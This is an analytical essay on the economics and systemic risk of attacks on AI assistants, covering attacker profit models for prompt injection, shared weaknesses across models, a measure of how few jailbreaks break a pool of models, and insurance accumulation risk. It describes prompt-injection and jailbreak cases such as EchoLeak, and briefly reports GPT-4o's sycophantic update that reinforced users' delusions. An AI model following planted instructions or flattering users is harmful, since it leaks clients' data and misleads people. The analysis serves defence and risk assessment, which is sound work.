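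Many attacks that would work never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year although their security is often poor. Someone who attacks a million people at once can't study each of them, and the attack has to make money on average. Security advice usually assumes instead that an attacker will find the weakest point in each person's defences.

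Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who knew the name could empty the account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker could steal from the few accounts that used them as passwords.

The economics can be written as

profit = n × (p × G − c) − F

where n is the number of targets, p the chance of success against each, G the gain from a success, c the cost of trying one target and F the cost of preparing the attack. Suppose a prompt injection costs $10,000 to develop, works on one assistant in 1,000 and earns $50 each time. The expected gain is 5 cents per assistant. If reaching each one costs 1 cent, the attacker makes 4 cents per target and breaks even at 250,000 targets. Wider deployment makes this attack worthwhile.

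If the attacker has to research each firm first, at a cost of 10 cents per target, they lose 5 cents on each attempt. More deployments help an attacker cover the fixed cost only when each attempt makes money, so they can't make this attack profitable.

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, asked how popular a target has to be before criminals switch to it. At the time, they wrote malware for Windows and largely ignored Macs. O'Donnell assumed that Windows users ran antivirus software that stopped a share d of attacks, and that Mac users ran none. If m is the Mac's share of all computers, attacks on the two platforms pay equally well when

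(1 − d) × (1 − m) = m

which gives m = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d). With antivirus software that stops 80% of attacks, the threshold is one computer in six, or about 16%, as Engadget (2011) reports.

Criminals began attacking Macs in large numbers before Apple reached the market share that O'Donnell's model had predicted. In 2012, when Apple had about 11% of the market, malware called Flashback infected more than 650,000 Macs, according to The Conversation. Sparrowvsrevolution's *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware* reports O'Donnell's explanation that Windows antivirus software had probably been better than the model assumed, which made Macs attractive targets at a smaller market share. The formula gives a threshold of 11% when that software stops about 88% of attacks.

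For criminals, the main alternative to prompt injection is fraud against people. In a simple model, they will switch to attacking AI assistants when assistants are common enough and easy enough to fool compared with the people they serve. Better email filters for human readers could make that switch happen sooner, while better-defended assistants would delay it. In practice, a criminal can attack both, and one email can be written to deceive both a person and an assistant.

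Attacks may also grow more slowly than deployment because the supply of attackers is limited. If the number of assistants doubles but criminals send the same number of malicious emails, the share of emails that carry an attack halves and the total loss doesn't change. But when twice as many agents read the same planted web page, the attacker gets twice as many chances without doing any more work.

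Google expects attacks to increase because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets, which raises G in the profit formula, and because criminals can use AI agents to make attacks cheaper, which lowers c. An agent that can look up a firm's clients and write a convincing email for a few cents could make some attacks profitable that Florêncio and Herley would have ruled out. The premise about attackers is plausible for cheap attacks that work on many systems, but there is little sign yet of a large criminal market for prompt injection.

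### How scale helps defenders

A provider with many customers can fix a weakness for all of them at once. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, for example, protected every organisation that used Copilot online. The cost of a fix hardly depends on the number of users, so a provider with more customers can afford to spend more on security. It can also pay more in bug bounties, which Google offers for its AI products.

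Large providers also see attacks sooner. Suppose a new prompt injection affects one deployment in 10,000 each day, one victim in 100 reports it, and the provider needs three reports to recognise the attack and then two days to block it. It takes about 300 victims to produce three reports, however many deployments there are. The delay is more costly for a larger provider:

| Deployments | Victims per day | Victims before the third report | Victims during the two-day repair | Total | Risk per deployment |
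|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 0.023% |

With ten times as many deployments, each one is less than half as likely to be attacked, but there are 4.6 times as many victims. Faster repair would reduce the difference.

Shared detection should work well against the injections now on the web, because most are copies. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. But financially motivated criminals would have more reason to reword their attacks. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and for all.

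Defenders would gain a more lasting advantage if each system contained a limited number of flaws and people gradually found and fixed them all. Researchers have debated whether this happens with ordinary software. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If flaws turn up just as often after years of repairs, the repairs have done little to reduce the number that remain.

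Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the version in which each one first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Using one model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the reports covered about 68% of the old flaws that existed.

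Finding half of the old flaws still took at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were looking, so part of the decline could reflect less searching. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both became more secure with time, although developers did not necessarily write safer new code.

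These results apply better to the software around a model than to the model itself. Old flaws in OpenBSD could become scarce because 61% of its final code had not changed since the start of the study. AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model has new weights, so it may be vulnerable to new attacks even if it resists old ones. Connecting models to email, payments and other services also adds new code that developers have had no time to improve.

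The case for defenders therefore depends on each new model being much more robust than the last. In Google DeepMind's tests, moving from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon cut the share of scenarios that attackers broke by a factor of about 7.5 when they had 150 queries, but only 2.9 when they had 320. If real losses fell in the same proportion, only the 7.5-fold reduction would offset a 3.5-fold rise in use like the one OpenAI reported. Customers would also have to adopt the new model, and many still use older or cheaper ones.

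Whether defences will improve fast enough is uncertain. They could easily do so against attacks that providers can recognise and block centrally, but less easily against skilled attacks on agents whose permissions keep expanding.

### How each attack scales

Prompt injection grows with the amount of text that AI systems read, but other attacks depend on different things:

| Attack | More users or deployments | More models trained | Wider query access | Broader permissions |
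|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | More victims per backdoored model | More chances to plant a backdoor | Little effect | More harm when the trigger appears |
| Membership inference | Little effect | More private datasets at risk | More people can test records | Little effect |
| Training-data extraction | Little effect once a text is public | More private datasets at risk | More attempts, especially where customers can fine-tune | Little effect |
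| Model extraction | Easier to hide among normal traffic | More models to copy | More ways to collect answers | Little effect |
| Prompt injection | More systems read planted text | Little effect | Easier to rehearse attacks | More harm per success |
| Self-spreading prompts | More contacts between assistants | Little effect | Easier to rehearse attacks | More ways to pass the attack on |
| Leaks from the service | More people affected by each breach | Little effect | Little effect | More sensitive data in logs |

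Wider deployment can increase total exposure to one attack but not another. If a provider's customers double but it trains no new models, twice as many assistants could read a malicious email, but the number of models containing a backdoor doesn't change.

Exposure to self-spreading prompts could grow faster than the number of deployments. Doubling the number of assistants from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. The real increase would be smaller because most assistants will never contact most others, but each new assistant can add a route for prompts to spread between existing ones.

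### Who deploys and who bears the loss

A higher total loss isn't always a reason to deploy fewer AI systems, because the benefits may grow faster than the losses. Some of the losses may also replace ones that would have happened anyway. For example, an assistant that is fooled by a malicious email may have taken over from an employee who would have been fooled too. E counts only losses that come through AI systems, so it can rise while fraud as a whole falls.

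People are more likely to weigh the benefits and risks of deployment well when they bear the losses themselves. Suppose an accounting firm saves $20,000 a year by letting its AI assistant read and send email, but the expected loss from attacks is $30,000 a year. If $25,000 of that loss would fall on clients, whose tax returns could leak, the firm expects to gain $15,000. It will probably go ahead, even though the expected result for the firm and its clients together is a loss of $10,000.

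The client can often do the least to reduce the risk. The provider can make the model more robust and the firm can restrict what the assistant may send, but Harlow may not know that the firm uses an assistant. Employees may also have little say. According to Mediasat, dots are on by default in organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise.

Contracts and laws can move some of the loss back to those who can prevent it. ChatGPT Wallet, for instance, keeps the card companies' existing protections for eligible disputes, so a customer whose agent makes a fraudulent purchase may get the money back. A client whose tax return is leaked has no comparable refund, but may be able to sue. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and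 August 2028.

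## Shared weaknesses and simultaneous failure

Two groups of AI deployments can have the same expected loss but very different losses in their worst years. If a thousand accounting firms use a thousand unrelated assistants, a new attack will probably work against only a few of them. If the firms all use the same model, an attack that works against one may work against all of them on the same day.

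### Expected loss and the chance of a very large loss

Suppose attackers have a probability p of compromising each of N deployments in a year. On average they compromise N × p of them, however similar or different the deployments are. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly number spreads around that average, also depends on ρ, the correlation between any two deployments:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

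Deployments fail independently when ρ is 0, and either all fail or none do when ρ is 1. Each deployment adds p × (1 − p) to the variance in the number of failures, and each pair of correlated deployments adds a little more. Because there are far more pairs than deployments, even a weak correlation can raise the variance substantially.

With 1,000 deployments and a p of 1%, the expected number of compromises is ten whatever the correlation. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 increases the variance from 9.9 to about 999, and the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32.

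The standard deviation doesn't show what the bad years look like. Both of these patterns have an average of ten and a ρ of 0.1:

- In about one year in 11, a shared flaw lets attackers compromise about 109 deployments. In other years they compromise none.
- In nine years out of ten, the deployments are independent and attackers compromise about ten. In the tenth year all 1,000 share one fate, which is nearly always to escape. About once in 1,000 years, attackers compromise all of them.

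Correlation also keeps the yearly number of compromises from becoming much more predictable, relative to its average, as deployments increase. With a million independent deployments, attackers would compromise about 10,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 100. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 31,500, more than three times the average, just as it was with 1,000 deployments. An insurer therefore can't make its losses predictable by signing up more customers of the same kind.

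### Monoculture in software

In farming, a monoculture is a field or region planted with a single crop, so one disease can wipe it out. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer suggests that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computer security, in 1997.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the idea widely known by arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows made up 94% of US consumer client software sales in 2002, so anyone writing a worm could assume that almost any computer it reached had the same flaws. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly for this reason. A spare computer protects against random faults, but not against an attack that works on the spare too. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to encourage the use of different operating systems.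 The trade association that published the paper had warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case, though it said the paper's conclusions were independent.

Geer later calculated the risk of total failure in a uniform network. If any infection spreads to every computer in a firm, and each of the firm's 5,000 computers has a probability x of catching it from outside, the probability that the whole firm goes down is 1 − (1 − x)^5000. This reaches 50% when x is only about 1 in 7,200.

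Customers may still choose the popular product because it works with everyone else's. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) calls the added security risk of a common product the "monoculture penalty". A buyer who chooses that product accepts the penalty and increases it for everyone else who uses it. Buyers have no reason to consider the added risk to others, so too many may choose the same product.

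### Monoculture in algorithms

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when several organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall without any attack or sudden shock, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them is on its own.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking.

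Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

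Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 2.236, slightly less than the 2.241 they would have got if both had ranked the candidates themselves. When the firms share a ranking, the second to choose has to take the next name on a list that may contain a mistake, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result doesn't cover other models of monoculture. For security, it matters more whether AI models that look different have the same weaknesses.

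### Systemic adversarial robustness

An attack success rate describes one model at a time, and a transfer test measures whether a single attack that breaks one model also breaks others. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure for attackers who can use several attacks. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. If no set of attacks can break that share, SAR is 1. A low value means that the models have weaknesses in common.

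For example, a pool might contain five models, A to E, and an attacker might have three attacks:

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, D |
| 3 | D, E |

The attacker needs only attack 1 to break 60% of the pool, so SAR is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The attacker needs attacks 1 and 3 to break all five models, so SAR is 0.4. In a second pool, each attack might break only one model, and SAR would be 0.6 for 60% of the pool and 1 for all of it. Someone who attacked each model separately could break every model in both pools, so ordinary success rates would not distinguish the two pools.

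Finding the smallest set of attacks that breaks every model is extremely slow for large problems, so the team's program uses a shortcut. It finds the attack that breaks the most models, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. This can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks A, B, C and D, a second breaks A, B and E, and a third breaks C, D and F. The program would start with the first attack and end up using all three, although the second and third are enough. Its estimates are therefore upper limits on the number of attacks needed, and a pool of models may be easier to break than they suggest.

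### Digit classifiers with different designs

The team first tested the measure on small image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. They trained three pools of 20 models. In the least varied pool, the models differed only in their random starting weights. The second pool also varied the training data and methods, and the third added different designs. The attacks made small changes to an image's pixels, and an attack counted as breaking a model if it changed the model's answer.

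The most varied pool had the highest SAR, even when the researchers allowed larger changes to the pixels. Using different designs protected a pool more than using different starting weights and training data.

The researchers then had one teacher model label 240,000 images of digits and trained the 20 models from the most varied pool on those labels. Afterwards, they needed substantially fewer distinct attacks to break 85% of the pool, although each individual model was about as hard to break as before. In this experiment, learning from the same teacher gave differently designed models similar weaknesses.

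### Language models with a common teacher

For language models, the attacks were jailbreaks made by adding a short piece of text to a harmful request. The researchers used a pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a more varied pool of eight models from five developers. They fine-tuned both pools on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then on reasoning written by Claude Opus. At each stage, they measured how many distinct attacks they needed, on average, for 100 harmful requests:

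| Pool | Target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | Break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | Break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

When the search failed to break enough models, the team counted one attack per model in the pool. Fine-tuning on both teachers reduced the number of attacks needed to break every model by 47% in the smaller pool and 29% in the larger one. Most of the decline came after training on Claude's output in the smaller pool and on DeepSeek's in the larger one, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

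Even the original pools had weaknesses in common, since little more than one attack was enough to break half of the six models.

Fine-tuning can also make each model easier to jailbreak, which would lower SAR even if the models shared no more weaknesses than before. In a separate pool of ten small models, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests that shared weaknesses account for part of the decline. A better test would compare these models with a pool in which each model learned from a different teacher, because any fine-tuning might weaken a model's refusals.

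Most of the attacks were also white-box. The team built the main ones using every model's token probabilities at once, and some others needed the weights. An attacker has this access to downloaded models but not to most closed ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend for one method that used only the models' text replies. But pools of six to ten fairly small models are weak evidence about the market as a whole, and an attack that makes a model answer a harmful question may not make an agent leak a client's file.

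The campaigns to copy Claude and other US models could spread weaknesses in the same way, although the companies involved build much larger models and train them on much more than copied answers. The study measured how similar students are to one another, so it doesn't show that an attack on a student will also work on its teacher.

There is some evidence that models also share weaknesses to prompt injection, since attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition often worked on other models.

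### Reliance on a few providers

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several similar models. A firm can reduce the risk from a single model's failure by having a second provider ready, but this may not help if similar models fail together.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one vulnerability could cause harm in several of them at once. Models developed separately may also have similar weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Bengio and colleagues add that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a model is used for, and that fixing a model already in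 use disrupts the services built on it.

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one event will produce claims from many customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. The estimate is probably rough because, according to the same paper, nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on these three companies.

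If the three providers had equal shares of that 80%, two deployments chosen at random would have about a 21% chance of using the same one. If pairs with the same provider had a correlation of 0.5 and all other pairs had none, the average correlation would be about 0.1, the value in the example with 1,000 deployments. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

To protect themselves, insurers currently exclude losses from large outages at a model provider from some policies and keep the maximum payout per policy low, in the tens of millions of dollars. But according to the same paper, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers may therefore have taken on a large shared risk without knowing its size. The paper recommends that they model specific disasters and estimate the losses to expect once in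 100 or 250 years, as they do for hurricanes. It was written partly by insurance companies and a firm that specialises in insuring AI, which would benefit from a larger market.

The paper also gives reasons losses might be smaller than the market shares suggest. Each provider runs several models with different weaknesses, many developers keep a second provider as a backup, and companies replace their models every few months. A backup is most useful in an outage. If an attacker has already made a thousand assistants send out their clients' tax returns, switching to another model won't undo the leak.

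Financial regulators have begun to treat AI providers as a possible common point of failure. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a UK law that lets the Treasury bring a supplier under direct supervision if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system. Shelby also points out that a model can fail without going offline. If a provider changes a model and its answers get worse, ordinary monitoring will still show the service working normally. Every customer could then have the same fault for some time before any of them noticed.

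### Has one flaw hit many deployments?

No publicly known attack has caused major losses across many deployments by exploiting a flaw in one model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reviewed the kinds of attack that could, including jailbreaks that work on every model and prompts that spread between agents. It found only demonstrations, none of which had lasted or led to a major loss.

Researchers have found flaws that exposed many customers at once. One could have leaked customer records from any agent built on Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce. Another, EchoLeak, put users of Microsoft 365 Copilot at similar risk. Both involved the software around the model as well as the model's tendency to follow text planted by attackers.

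The clearest case of one model change affecting a huge number of people is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was not an attack. The update made the model more agreeable, but many users found it sycophantic, and it sometimes reinforced people's delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The episode shows that a change to one model can reach all its users within days, and that the provider can reverse it just as quickly.

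### Would more variety help?

The same central control lets a provider repair a flaw for every customer at once. If the firms had used a hundred different assistants, someone would have had to find and fix the flaw in each one.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report on Microsoft, later qualified its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still considered monocultures dangerous but listed three problems with the comparison to crops. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have reached. AI deployments differ too, since one firm's assistant may be able to send email while another's can only display text.

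Second, variety requires money and expertise. Schneier would rather have one system that experts have secured than two that less skilled staff have set up.

Third, two kinds of system are little better than one. The variance formula partly supports this. If the 1,000 deployments were split equally between two unrelated models, with a correlation of 0.1 only among users of the same model, the standard deviation would fall from 32 to about 22. Ten equally popular models would reduce it to about 10. These figures assume that the models are unrelated, but the SAR results suggest that models with a common teacher are not.

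Variety can also increase the expected loss if it moves customers to weaker models. In Google DeepMind's tests, attackers with 320 queries broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios and GLM-5.3 in 99%. A rule that moved half of Argon's users to GLM-5.3 would raise the average success rate for the whole group to about 66%. The most robust models in recent tests came from the three largest providers, so concentration may currently protect some customers. That could change, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, was the easiest to attack in the 2025 competition.

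The US Air Force faced a similar choice when it planned to put the same software on all its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop of experts on the plan. The experts supported it because a single, carefully chosen configuration would prevent attacks that exploit wrong settings, which they believed were the most common kind of attack. But they warned that attackers would then turn to flaws in the software itself, which would be the same on every machine.

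Their solution was artificial diversity, which means making random changes to each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed location would usually fail. This protection doesn't always work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash. AI products can use similar methods around the model, such as the random button identifiers in ChatGPT Atlas. But these methods don't vary the model's weights, so a persuasive false instruction could still work on every copy.

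A second model can lower or raise a firm's risk, depending on how the firm uses it. Suppose planted instructions fool an accounting firm's assistant 5% of the time. If a second model checks every outgoing email and independently misses 5% of the bad ones, only 0.25% of the attacks get through. If the same texts fool both models, the rate stays at 5%, so the firm should avoid a checker trained from the same teacher model as the assistant. But if the firm runs the two models as separate assistants, each with access to client files, an attacker needs to fool only one of them. If each fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, the chance of a leak rises to 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%.
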